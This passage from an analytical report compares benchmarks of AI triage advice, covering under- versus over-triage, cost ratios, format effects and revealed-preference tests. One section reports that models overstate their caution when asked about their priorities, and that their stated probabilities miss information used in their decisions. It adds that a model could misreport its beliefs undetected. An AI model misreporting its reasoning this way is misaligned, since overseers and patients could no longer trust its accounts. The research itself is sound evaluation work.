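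The difference was much larger in an experiment on a single asthma case. When three of the models had to choose a letter, they chose the emergency department in 4, 6 and 0 of 25 answers. When they answered in their own words, all three recommended it all 25 times, so the under-triage recorded for them came from the forced-choice format. The other two models, both versions of Anthropic's Claude, were right every time in both formats.

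But this asthma case was not from the original test, and the main comparison had also changed the models' background instructions. The second study fixed both problems by testing six models on the original 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, in several formats. This time, free text did slightly worse overall than the original prompt (78.7% versus 81.8%). The best format, at 84.4%, was a patient-style message that the model had to answer with a single letter.

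The table shows how many answers to the four emergency vignettes recommended less urgent care than the emergency department. A range means that the two language models that sorted the free-text answers produced different counts.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient-style message, one letter | Six models, patient-style message, free text |
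|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 21% | 50% |

The free-text column has nearly the same miss rate as ChatGPT Health, but for a different reason. All of these misses were at level C. For the asthma case, the typical advice was to be seen within hours at urgent care or an emergency department. For ketoacidosis, the advice was to check blood sugar and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the person couldn't take them. The scale has no level for same-day care, so the sorting models had to classify this advice as either "within 24 to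 48 hours" or "emergency department now".

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the 52% depends on the format and on how researchers convert prose into a single-letter answer. They also acknowledge that each format produced a new answer, so the models may really have recommended less urgent care when writing freely. The AcuityBench results have the same ambiguity, since chat answers there were also less urgent than single-letter answers.

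The second column of figures makes it hard to argue that the format alone explains ChatGPT Health's failures. Given the original prompt and the asthma case with test results, the six models chose the emergency department every time, whereas ChatGPT Health usually didn't. The format was the same, so something about ChatGPT Health must account for at least part of the difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that it was running on GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and OpenAI's instructions to the system may also have contributed.

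Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest comparing their results with ChatGPT Health's answers to the same basic versions of the four vignettes, where it missed one of four (25%). This comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was, because the basic version of the symptoms-only asthma case happened to be the only one of 16 versions that it sent to the emergency department.

The symptoms-only asthma case is different because every model often gave a less urgent answer than D in every format. Either the models make the same mistake or the label is too strict. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the emergencies ChatGPT Health under-triaged. But a physician on the Macquarie team, who reviewed 24 free-text answers without knowing how the sorting models had classified them, thought level C was appropriate for the one about this case. The argument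 for D is stronger when the message includes the raised carbon dioxide and low oxygen, but the label was the same without them. One physician's view of one answer isn't enough to settle the question, but a panel of emergency physicians could do so by labelling the symptoms-only version without seeing the test results.

### Looking inside the models

In a follow-up study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of the format inside three small open models (two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B). They recorded the models' internal activity on the 60 vignettes and trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether D was an accepted answer. The classifier was almost always right (AUC 0.95 to 1.00), whether or not multiple-choice instructions followed the case.

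The similarity between the formats is almost guaranteed, because these models process text in order and the instructions came after the case. The result from just before the model chooses a letter is more informative. At that point, the classifier detected urgency less reliably, the features that had responded to medical content were inactive, and the activity mostly reflected the multiple-choice instructions. This is consistent with a model registering an emergency and still choosing the wrong letter, but a classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

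Switching from multiple choice to free text raised accuracy by 17 points in the smallest of the three models but lowered it by 10 and 7 points in the other two, though the 7-point drop could easily be chance. Multiple choice therefore doesn't consistently understate what a model can do, and no fixed adjustment for format can correct a published miss rate.

### From vignettes to real error rates

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and was available only to a limited number of users at the time. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Healthcare Brew that people will use such tools for triage even if OpenAI says they aren't meant for diagnosis, so researchers need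 to find out where the tools fail.

OpenAI's objection is fair. In the second Macquarie study, 37% of free-text answers asked the patient at least one question, and 60% made the advice to seek more urgent care conditional on information the model didn't have. A single letter records the model's best guess before the patient replies. But the objection doesn't show that real conversations go better. A patient might misjudge their breathing, leave before answering or give a falsely reassuring reply.

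Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that ChatGPT Health is unlikely to perform better in real use, because real users provide less complete information than a vignette does. But in their ketoacidosis tests, it did worse with more information. It missed none of the 16 cases when it had only the symptoms, but five of 16 when it also had lab results, some of which it described as reassuring. Missing information can make a system more cautious as well as less accurate, so it isn't obvious whether vignettes overstate or understate real performance.

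To measure the real miss rate, a test would need a realistic mix of illnesses as well as realistic messages. Suppose ChatGPT Health misses 87.5% of asthma attacks like the one in the test, 15.6% of ketoacidosis cases and no other emergencies. If asthma makes up 10% of users' emergencies and ketoacidosis 5%, it misses 9.5% of all emergencies. If each makes up 1%, it misses about 1%. Ramaswamy and colleagues had no data on actual use to show what the mix is. A reviewer suggested that people with true emergencies would mostly call an ambulance instead of asking a chatbot. If so, those who do ask may more often have emergencies that don't look like emergencies, such as the asthma case.

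The number of different illnesses also matters, and running the same six illnesses thousands of times does not increase it. A system that failed on half of all textbook emergencies would still pass four chosen at random about 6% of the time. Supporting a claim like OpenAI's 99% sensitivity with vignettes would require a system to handle about 300 different emergencies without a miss, because a system that missed 1% of emergencies would still get through 300 in a row about 5% of the time.

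Vignettes are much better than studies of real conversations at finding specific faults, because researchers can change one detail and keep everything else the same. This let the researchers show that normal lab results made the crisis banner disappear. A developer can also rerun the same vignette after an update to check whether a fault is gone.

Outsiders can no longer do this for the system that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested because, as Yamin and colleagues note, it is no longer publicly accessible. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that OpenAI rolled out a new version, Health in ChatGPT, in July. Newer models may well do better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 test on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases.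 The two studies used different cases, so comparing their miss rates doesn't show how much OpenAI's models have improved.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask questions before it gives its final advice. This would remove the most artificial feature of the test while keeping the cases comparable. To estimate the real miss rate, though, researchers would have to follow actual users, including those the chatbot told to stay home, and find out who was seriously ill.

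## Benchmarks that count errors by direction

Five benchmarks published in 2026 report separately how often AI models advise too little care and how often they advise too much. Readers can use those figures to rank the models again, counting a missed illness for more than a false alarm. The most accurate model often loses first place, and in one benchmark a model moves from last to first.

### One benchmark ranked at three cost ratios

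*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) contains 500 cases rebuilt from online consultations, mock appointments and patients' messages to doctors. Each case gives the patient's story in one to three stages, and at each stage the model answers using only what the patient has said so far. The correct response is to ask for missing information, advise self-care or monitoring, recommend a non-urgent appointment, or recommend urgent (same-day or emergency) care. For example, if someone writes only that they feel dizzy and asks what to do, the correct response is to ask for more information.

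The main test covers 11 models and 269 stages from 123 cases. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, helped write the cases and sorted every answer into one of the four types, but it was also one of the models tested. Two people checked 120 of its classifications and agreed with 95% and 85% of them, with no sign that it favoured OpenAI's models. The labels deserve more caution, because only 98 of the 269 come directly from what the patient's original doctor recommended. Hua and colleagues inferred most of the others from a doctor's conditional advice or from what information was missing.

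The models answered once with no instructions and once with a short instruction to be brief, be safe and give the right next step. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed the smallest share of urgent cases, 9.8%, but 39.4% of all its answers were over-triage. Gemini Pro showed the opposite pattern, with 11.2% over-triage and 42.8% under-triage.

The benchmark treats asking for information as the lowest level of care, so its over-triage figures can include answers that falsely reassure. A model that tells the dizzy person to rest at home without asking anything is counted as over-triaging, even though that answer is false reassurance if the dizziness comes from a stroke. The models asked for information in only 33.5% of the answers where they should have.

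The results for urgent care are easier to interpret because they depend only on whether the answer recommends it. Of the 269 stages, 51 called for urgent care and 218 did not, and the published percentages convert exactly into whole numbers of errors. The table totals the harm from these errors, counting each needless recommendation of urgent care as one unit and giving each missed urgent case one of three weights. The totals and ranks were calculated for this report.

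| Model, with the short instruction | Urgent cases missed | False alarms | Harm at 1:1 (rank) | Harm at 5:1 (rank) | Harm at 20:1 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 14 | 9 | 23 (1) | 79 (8) | 289 (9) |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 10 | 14 | 24 (2) | 64 (4) | 214 (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 18 | 25 (3=) | 53 (1) | 158 (3) |
| Qwen3-32B | 10 | 15 | 25 (3=) | 65 (5) | 215 (5) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 11 | 18 | 29 (5) | 73 (6) | 238 (6) |
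| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 18 | 30 (6=) | 78 (7) | 258 (7) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13 | 17 | 30 (6=) | 82 (9) | 277 (8) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 29 | 1 | 30 (6=) | 146 (11) | 581 (11) |
| Gemini Pro | 19 | 13 | 32 (9) | 108 (10) | 393 (10) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6 | 32 | 38 (10) | 62 (3) | 152 (2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 36 | 41 (11) | 61 (2) | 136 (1) |
| Urgent care for everyone | 0 | 218 | 218 | 218 | 218 |

GPT-5.5 ranks last when false reassurance and false alarm are weighted equally (1:1), second when false reassurance counts five times as much (5:1), and first at 20:1. MedGemma, Google's open medical model, ranks first at 1:1 and ninth at 20:1. Claude Opus 4.7 has the lowest total harm at ratios between about 1.3:1 and 9:1, and GPT-5.5 has the lowest above 9:1. At 20:1, six of the 11 models do more harm than sending everyone to urgent care, and above about 36:1 all of them do.

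The 9:1 figure is fragile because it comes from GPT-5.5 missing only two fewer urgent cases than Opus and raising 18 more false alarms. If GPT-5.5 had missed one more case, the two models would change places at 18:1. Small differences in rank mean little for the same reason, but GPT-5.5's rise from last to first and MedGemma's fall are large enough to take seriously. HuatuoGPT-o1, a small open medical model, may have done badly partly because the benchmark limits each answer to 300 tokens (about 225 words), and the model failed to finish 500 of its 538 answers across the two runs.

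Hua and colleagues consider the answers given without any instruction closer to ordinary use. The models rank differently in those answers, but their order changes just as much with the cost ratio. Gemini Pro ranks first at 1:1 and second to last at 20:1, while Gemini Flash Lite rises from eighth to first.

The main score in CARE-Bench is *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the four types of response. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest macro-F1 with the instruction, 63.4 out of 100, up from 44.5 without it. But the instruction also raised Haiku's missed urgent cases from eight to 12, while cutting its false alarms from 31 to 18. If a missed urgent case is more than 3.25 times as bad as a false alarm, the instruction made Haiku's advice on urgent care worse.

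The ranking also depends on where the four responses are divided. If a false alarm means any needless recommendation to see a professional, GPT-5.4 Mini ranks first at 20:1 and GPT-5.5 ranks fifth. At that ratio, telling everyone to see a professional would beat all 11 models. But 20:1 is hard to defend for this division, because many of the misses would only delay a routine appointment.

### Models that are accurate and models that are cautious

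The same tension appears in mental health cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 vignettes, 28 at each of four urgency levels. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes, a psychiatrist checked them, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned each one into a long message from the patient or a relative. Each message contained everything needed to judge the urgency, so the chatbots didn't have to ask questions.

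Accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 71.8%, yet the 15 models under-triaged only 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by one level. All 763 other errors were over-triage. The least accurate model, GPT-4o, missed no emergencies, while the most accurate, Grok-4, missed one of 26. On the 109 cases that both models answered, GPT-4o over-triaged 64 and Grok-4 over-triaged 30. GPT-4o is therefore the better model if missing an emergency is more than 34 times as bad as recommending more urgent care than necessary. This comparison depends on one missed case, so it is a poor reason to choose GPT-4o, but it shows how little we can infer about missed emergencies from the 30-point gap in accuracy.

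Most of that gap comes from where the models set their cut-offs. All 15 models ranked the cases by urgency about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.87. Weilnhammer and colleagues then found the relabelling that made each model's answers most accurate, for example reading "within 48 hours" as "within a week". They tested these relabellings on reworded messages about the same cases, using the 13 models still available. Average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and no model caught fewer emergencies. The relabellings might do less well on new cases, because they were fitted to these ones.

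The reference labels have an operating point too. Fifty clinicians also rated the vignettes, and they often chose a higher level than the one the vignette was written to represent. On the vignettes where at least three quarters of them agreed, the models' over-triage rate was 36.1% against the original labels but 23.1% against the clinicians' labels. The share of missed emergencies moved the other way, to 8.1% of the cases that clinicians considered emergencies. Some of the apparent excess of caution was therefore a disagreement about the labels. (The clinicians were not all specialists in the subject. Only one was recorded as a psychiatrist, and most had no recorded specialty.)

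In AcuityBench, Linzmayer and colleagues found that no model was best on both errors. The next table shows results for four of the 12 models on the 527 cases with a single agreed level of urgency.

| Model | Forced choice: correct | Too high | Too low | Chat answer: correct | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 71.9% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% | 76.7% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
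| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% | 67.7% | 3.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 25.1% | 4.2% | 78.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

Opus was the most accurate when the models had to choose a level, but Gemini 2.5 Pro does less harm than Opus if an answer that is too low is more than about 2.3 times as bad as one that is too high. If it is five times as bad, GPT-5-mini falls from third to ninth and Gemini 2.5 Flash rises from eighth to third. These comparisons count an error of one level the same as an error of three.

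In the chat answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash has both the highest accuracy and the lowest under-triage, so it ranks first whether under-triage counts the same as over-triage (1:1) or more. Chat answers tend to be less urgent, so there was little over-triage to weigh against the under-triage. The answer format can matter more than the exact ratio when choosing a chatbot, since Opus drops from first to sixth in accuracy when the models answer in their own words.

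Linzmayer and colleagues also measured caution in 170 further cases where two neighbouring urgency levels both counted as correct. When the models gave a correct answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the more urgent level 75% of the time and GPT-5-mini 37%. Both choices score the same on accuracy, though choosing the more urgent level sends considerably more people to hospital.

The choice of model can depend on which illnesses count as serious, even among cautious models. Zhou and Li tested six fairly small models on the 300 patient messages described in the first section. Claude Haiku 4.5, with 12 worked examples in its prompt, had the best macro-F1, at 0.475. GPT-4o-mini, also with 12 examples, scored 0.404 but had the lowest under-triage rate, at 5.3%. It rated 62 of the 63 urgent or emergency cases as at least urgent, compared with 55 for Haiku.

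For emergencies alone, however, Haiku did slightly better, labelling 17 of the 26 correctly compared with 16 for GPT-4o-mini. That difference is well within chance. Someone who mainly wants to avoid missing urgent cases would choose GPT-4o-mini, but there is no clear reason to prefer either model for identifying patients who should leave for hospital immediately.

### A published set of costs

Most benchmarks report false reassurance and false alarms but leave readers to weigh them. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) also provides weights. Its 200 invented cases of patients with fever draw on statistics from 1,200 visits to 19 primary health centres in Nigeria. For each case, a model must choose between treatment at the centre, same-day referral to hospital and immediate referral. The table shows the weight given to each decision in the "balanced" scenario, which is meant to reflect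 a Nigerian health centre with moderate resources.

| Correct decision | Model says treat here | Model says refer today | Model says refer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat here | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Refer today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Refer now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

Gabriel and Olawuyi penalize keeping an emergency at the health centre about seven times as heavily as sending a patient with a minor illness to hospital immediately. They penalize referring an emergency later that day four times as heavily as rushing a less urgent patient. They give reasons for the order of the penalties, such as the danger of delay and the risk of overwhelming hospitals, but they describe the numbers as illustrative and say a health system would have to calibrate them before use.

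The benchmark's first version shows why such weights are useful. It counted an emergency as handled safely if the model recommended any referral. All three models tested scored 100%, even though Llama 3.1 8B chose "refer today" for 77 of the 100 emergencies. With bacterial meningitis or sepsis, that delay could be fatal.

Gabriel and Olawuyi report a different winner under each of three sets of penalties for errors. When missed emergencies carried the largest penalty, referring everyone immediately had the lowest average penalty per patient, at 0.70, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.91. When needless referrals were heavily penalized, Llama 3.1 8B came first at 1.31, but referring everyone the same day was close behind at 1.33. Both refer-everyone policies ignore the patient's symptoms.

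The paper reports that Llama 3.3 70B narrowly beat Sonnet in the balanced scenario, scoring 1.86 to Sonnet's 1.91, where lower is better. These scores don't follow from the printed weights. Both models sent all 100 emergencies to hospital immediately. Of the 60 patients who needed referral that day, Sonnet sent 51 immediately and kept four at the health centre, while Llama sent 34 immediately and kept 21. Sonnet also referred 19 of the 40 patients whom the centre could have treated, and Llama referred nine. Depending on how many of these needless referrals were immediate, the average score is between 0.71 and 0.90 for Sonnet and between 0.91 and 1.00 for Llama, so Sonnet wins in either case. The choice of weights still affects the ranking, but the reported winner in this scenario is probably wrong, and the scores in the other two scenarios need checking as well.

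### Rubric points and grades of harm

Some benchmarks grade whole answers instead of levels of urgency. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses criteria that 262 physicians wrote for answers in 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, positive for things an answer should do and negative for things it should avoid. A model's score on a conversation is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible, and the benchmark averages these scores.

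An error's effect on a model's score depends on its points as a share of the points available in that conversation, so the points alone don't show how heavily one error counts against another. In an invented example, a model fails to send someone with a stroke to hospital and loses a 10-point criterion, out of 40 points available. In another conversation, it sends someone with a cold to hospital and gets a 5-point penalty, out of 20 available. The missed stroke carries twice as many points, but each error lowers the model's score for that conversation by 25 percentage points, so the two count equally. Adding ten points' worth of criteria about clear explanations to the stroke conversation would make the missed stroke count for less than the unnecessary hospital visit.

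The model could also score 75% on the stroke conversation by meeting all the other criteria. In practice, several criteria may cover the same mistake, which would lower the score further. The relative weight of the two kinds of error therefore varies between conversations, and the overall score doesn't show it.

The points are based on physicians' judgements of how important each criterion was, which is reasonable for grading a single answer. But assigning a criterion 10 points doesn't require anyone to decide how many needless trips to hospital are as bad as one missed stroke. This omission matters more when developers use rubric points as rewards in training.

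In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured potential harm more directly. They tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had consulted specialists. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for whether they were appropriate and how much harm they could cause. The models' recommendations could cause severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and omissions made up 76.6% of the errors.

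Grading errors by severity removes a weakness of plain error counts, which treat missing a torn artery the same as missing a mild infection. If a benchmark then counts only severe errors, it gives a severe omission and a severe commission equal weight. This 1:1 ratio is much easier to defend than a 1:1 ratio between misses and false alarms, because the experts have already taken the harm into account. However, such a benchmark ignores lesser harms, no matter how many there are. A needless emergency visit rarely does severe harm to the patient, so a model could send thousands of well people to hospital and barely raise its count of severe harms.

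Omissions and commissions also don't correspond exactly to false reassurance and false alarm. Failing to stop a dangerous drug is an omission, but it doesn't necessarily reassure anyone that they are well. Because NOHARM tests advice to doctors, who can reject a bad suggestion, its harm rates don't apply to patients who ask a chatbot directly.

### Correcting for the mix of cases

All five benchmarks contain many serious cases, because their designers wanted enough of them to measure misses.

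| Benchmark | Cases scored | Share at the most urgent level |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 269 stages | 19% |
| Linzmayer and colleagues, cases with one agreed level | 527 | 50% |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 112 | 25% |
| Zhou and Li | 300 | 9% |
| Gabriel and Olawuyi | 200 | 50% |

As with the ChatGPT Health test, the results change at a lower, more realistic base rate. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users need urgent care. At their CARE-Bench error rates, GPT-5.5 would miss about two of them and raise 162 false alarms, while Opus would miss about 2.7 and raise 81. If one miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, total harm is 201 units for GPT-5.5 and 136 for Opus. GPT-5.5 falls from first on the benchmark to ninth, and Opus is first. GPT-5.5 has a lower harm total than Opus only at ratios above about 103:1, compared with 9:1 at the benchmark's own base rate.

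At 5:1, HuatuoGPT-o1 moves from last place to first because it raises almost no false alarms. Five of the 11 models do more harm than a model that never recommended urgent care would.

A shortcut gives the same results. When only two outcomes count, the ranking depends on the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm, multiplied by the odds of illness. The odds are 51 to 218 on CARE-Bench and 20 to 980 in the example, about 11.5 times lower. Two models therefore change places at a weight ratio 11.5 times higher in the example, and ranking the models at 1:1 on the benchmark gives the same order as ranking them at 11.5:1 among these users. On a benchmark where half the cases are emergencies, 1:1 would correspond to 49:1. Adding emergencies to a test therefore makes plain accuracy more sensitive to misses, but how much more depends on how the designers chose the cases, not on how bad the errors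 are.

With four levels, each level needs its own weight. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave every level the same number of cases, and average accuracy was 53%. With the mix of levels that Zhou and Li found in their 300 messages, it would be about 43%, because the models did best on emergencies, which are rare. Gemini 3.1 Pro would also overtake Grok-4 as the most accurate model, 72% to 65%, because it was right about 26 of the 28 least urgent cases. (The messages cover general medicine rather than psychiatry, so this only illustrates the size of the correction.)

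A different mix of patients would also change the results on IyawoBench. With the published penalties, Llama 3.1 8B's total is more than four times Sonnet's, mainly because Llama delays referral in emergencies. If 5% of patients needed immediate referral, 15% needed referral that day and the health centre could treat the rest, Llama's penalty would be 0.71 to 0.79 and Sonnet's would be 0.69 to 1.45. Which model is better would then depend on how many of Sonnet's needless referrals were immediate.

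Linzmayer and colleagues tested how the mix of cases affects model results in AcuityBench, where most emergencies come from HealthBench. Giving the four levels equal weight lowered every model's accuracy but moved no model more than three places in the ranking. Leaving out the messages from Reddit moved GPT-5-mini from third to eighth. These tests used accuracy in the forced-choice format, so they don't show whether a ranking based on harm would be equally stable.

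False-alarm rates are probably different in real use, and reweighting can't correct for that. Of the 218 stages in CARE-Bench that didn't call for urgent care, 95 called for a non-urgent appointment, and many of the rest were descriptions too vague to judge. Real users also ask about vitamins and exercise, and a model is unlikely to send them to hospital for that. If both models' false-alarm rates were half as high in real use, GPT-5.5 would overtake Opus at about 52:1 instead of 103:1. A benchmark could reduce this uncertainty by reporting false alarms separately for each kind of non-urgent question.

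Reweighting can't make a miss rate more precise. GPT-5.5 missed five of 51 urgent cases, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 3% to 21%, even if every stage counts as an independent case. To tell a model that misses 1% of emergencies from one that misses 2%, a benchmark would need roughly 2,000 different emergencies, and collecting that many from ordinary use would take a very large sample. It therefore makes sense for benchmarks to include a much higher share of emergencies than ordinary use does, provided they publish the errors at each level of urgency so others can reweight them.

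## Experiments that separate a model's risk estimate from its caution

Benchmarks can measure how often a model gives false reassurance or raises a false alarm, but they can't show whether it misjudged the risk or applied the wrong threshold. Researchers can tell the two apart by asking the same model for a probability and, separately, for a decision.

### Two questions about the same patient

Yamin and colleagues measured a model's risk estimates and its decisions separately, using the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test. In one vignette, a 58-year-old ex-smoker has passed red urine once, without pain, and now feels fine. The researchers asked the model for the probability, from 0 to 1, that he needed emergency care immediately, without mentioning costs or decisions. They gave it the same description in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit the other,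 and asked whether he should go to the emergency department, yes or no.

They asked both questions about 1,248 case variants and looked for the threshold that best explained each model's decisions. Suppose a model sends 10% of the patients it rates at 5% risk, 50% of those it rates at 20%, and 90% of those it rates at 35%. Its threshold is 20%, where its decisions are evenly split, and the implied cost ratio is 80/20, or 4:1.

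The method comes from economics, where researchers infer what people value from what they choose. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had adapted it to language models two months earlier. With two options, it amounts to fitting this equation to the decisions:

log-odds of sending = *p* × *M* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

Here *p* is the stated probability, *M* is the weight on a missed emergency and *F* is the weight on a false alarm. The right-hand side is zero when *p* × *M* equals (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the usual threshold rule with a missed emergency weighted *M*/*F* times as heavily as a false alarm. In the example, *M* is about 11.7 and *F* about 2.9, which puts the threshold at 20%. Doubling both weights would leave the threshold unchanged but make the decisions change more sharply around it. The ratio therefore measures the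 model's caution, and the size of the weights measures its consistency. In the triage experiment, a single threshold generally reproduced 80% to 100% of a model's decisions.

### Similar rankings, different defaults

The experiment tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning (how much the model works through a problem before it answers), for a total of 18 configurations. All 18 ranked the cases well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99.

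These figures rest on few cases. Ignoring variations in details such as race and sex, the main test compares four descriptions of emergencies, covering two illnesses, with 32 descriptions of other problems. An AUC of 0.95 means that a model put about six of the 128 possible pairs in the wrong order. When Yamin and colleagues used all the cases, and also counted as emergencies those for which doctors had accepted either of the two most urgent levels, the AUCs fell to between 0.86 and 0.94.

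The default cost ratios varied much more. All of them weighted a missed emergency more heavily than a needless visit, but the weighting ranged from moderate to strong and changed with both the model and the reasoning setting. A developer who turns reasoning down to save money may therefore change how many people the model advises to go to hospital.

ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Other model families in the comparison caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage to an unstated preference for avoiding needless visits. Their main evidence is that GPT-5-mini, the model ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on, ranked emergencies well. When they told GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no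 increase in false alarms.

This explanation is incomplete. Lowering a threshold normally adds some false alarms, so part of the gain may have come from GPT-5-mini applying its own estimates more consistently. Yamin and colleagues also acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate. No threshold, and therefore no cost ratio, can explain that gap, and they suggest that the tool may not have followed one consistent ratio. ChatGPT Health also had to choose among four levels of urgency, while GPT-5-mini only had to answer yes or no. Judged by its own estimates, GPT-5-mini leaned towards safety by default, so any preference ChatGPT Health had against hospital visits probably came from something OpenAI had added or from the format of the test.

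### What a stated probability means

All of this assumes that the probability a model states reflects the estimate it uses to decide. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using four diagnosis tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. They tested GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

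If a model's stated probability contains everything it has picked up about whether a patient is ill, also knowing its decision shouldn't help predict who is ill. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, and 30% of those it diagnoses as ill are ill, compared with 15% of the rest. Its decisions then contain information that is missing from the stated probability. Yamin and colleagues found such extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the amount was usually small for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, but by 15% for Llama.

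The decisions should also shift towards diagnosing illness as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one (Llama on fever), while the other six were inconclusive. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass both tests.

The models' risk estimates are also inconsistent with one another. If half of all patients have a fever, and a model gives a 30% risk with fever and 10% without, it should give 20% when it doesn't know whether the patient has a fever. In checks of this kind, the models were typically much less consistent than a simple statistical model.

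Random error in the stated probabilities has little effect on the implied cost ratio. In their work on revealed preferences, Yamin and colleagues added noise that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average, and the median ratio moved by at most 2.5%. Systematic error matters much more. Suppose a model halves every risk and sends people to hospital when its estimate is above 5%. Its implied ratio is 19:1, but it sends only people whose true risk is above 10%, which corresponds to 9:1. Most of the configurations in the triage experiment were poorly calibrated, so their implied ratios describe how they act on their own estimates and may be far from how they treat real risks.

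A model's own account of its priorities is even less reliable. When Yamin and colleagues asked models what cost ratios they would use, the models usually overstated the weight they gave to missed illness. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a rule using the self-reported costs predicted 24% of its decisions, while a rule using costs fitted to its decisions predicted 82%. The fitted costs have an advantage because they come from the same decisions they are tested on, but that can hardly explain a gap of 58 percentage points.

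A strong model's stated probabilities are useful for ranking patients and are a fair guide to what the model will advise. But readers shouldn't take "20%" to mean one patient in five unless someone has checked the model's estimates against real cases.

### Stating the cost ratio in the prompt

In the triage experiment, Yamin and colleagues also asked for decisions under seven stated cost ratios, from 1:100 (a needless visit is 100 times as bad as a missed emergency) to 100:1. In their published prompt, they list the costs as numbers, label the errors "false negative" and "false positive", and tell the model to minimise expected cost, although they describe the wording as ordinary language. Few worried patients would write such a prompt, so the results are better evidence of what a hospital or developer could achieve than of what an ordinary user could.

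The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratios closely over most of the range when they reasoned first, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to the ratios. They kept treating missed emergencies as much worse than needless visits, even when the prompt gave the opposite priority.

Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios such as 1:10 and 100:1. Some resistance may be desirable when a prompt treats a needless visit as ten times as bad as a missed emergency. But at 100:1, the same resistance keeps people at home when the hospital wanted to see them.

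Yamin and colleagues also gave the model the threshold directly, for example by telling it to answer yes if the probability was at least 0.09. The results were similar, which suggests that converting costs into a threshold wasn't the main difficulty.

Steering worked less well in the earlier diagnosis tasks, where Yamin and colleagues also let the models decline to give a diagnosis. The implied ratios usually moved towards the stated ones, but some fell short of them and others overshot. GPT-5's ratio moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek R1's did so more often than GPT-5's at either reasoning level.

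*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models barely responded to the stated penalty for a wrong answer on general knowledge and reasoning questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost the number of points named in the prompt, and skipping the question scored zero. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%. The models kept answering nearly everything, even at a penalty of 100 and on very hard questions.

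One of those models, GPT-5-mini, did follow the stated penalties for errors in the triage experiment when it reasoned first. Success on a yes-or-no triage question therefore doesn't guarantee success on other kinds of decision. A health chatbot has to judge both how urgent a problem is and whether it knows enough to answer.

### The mirror and coherence tests

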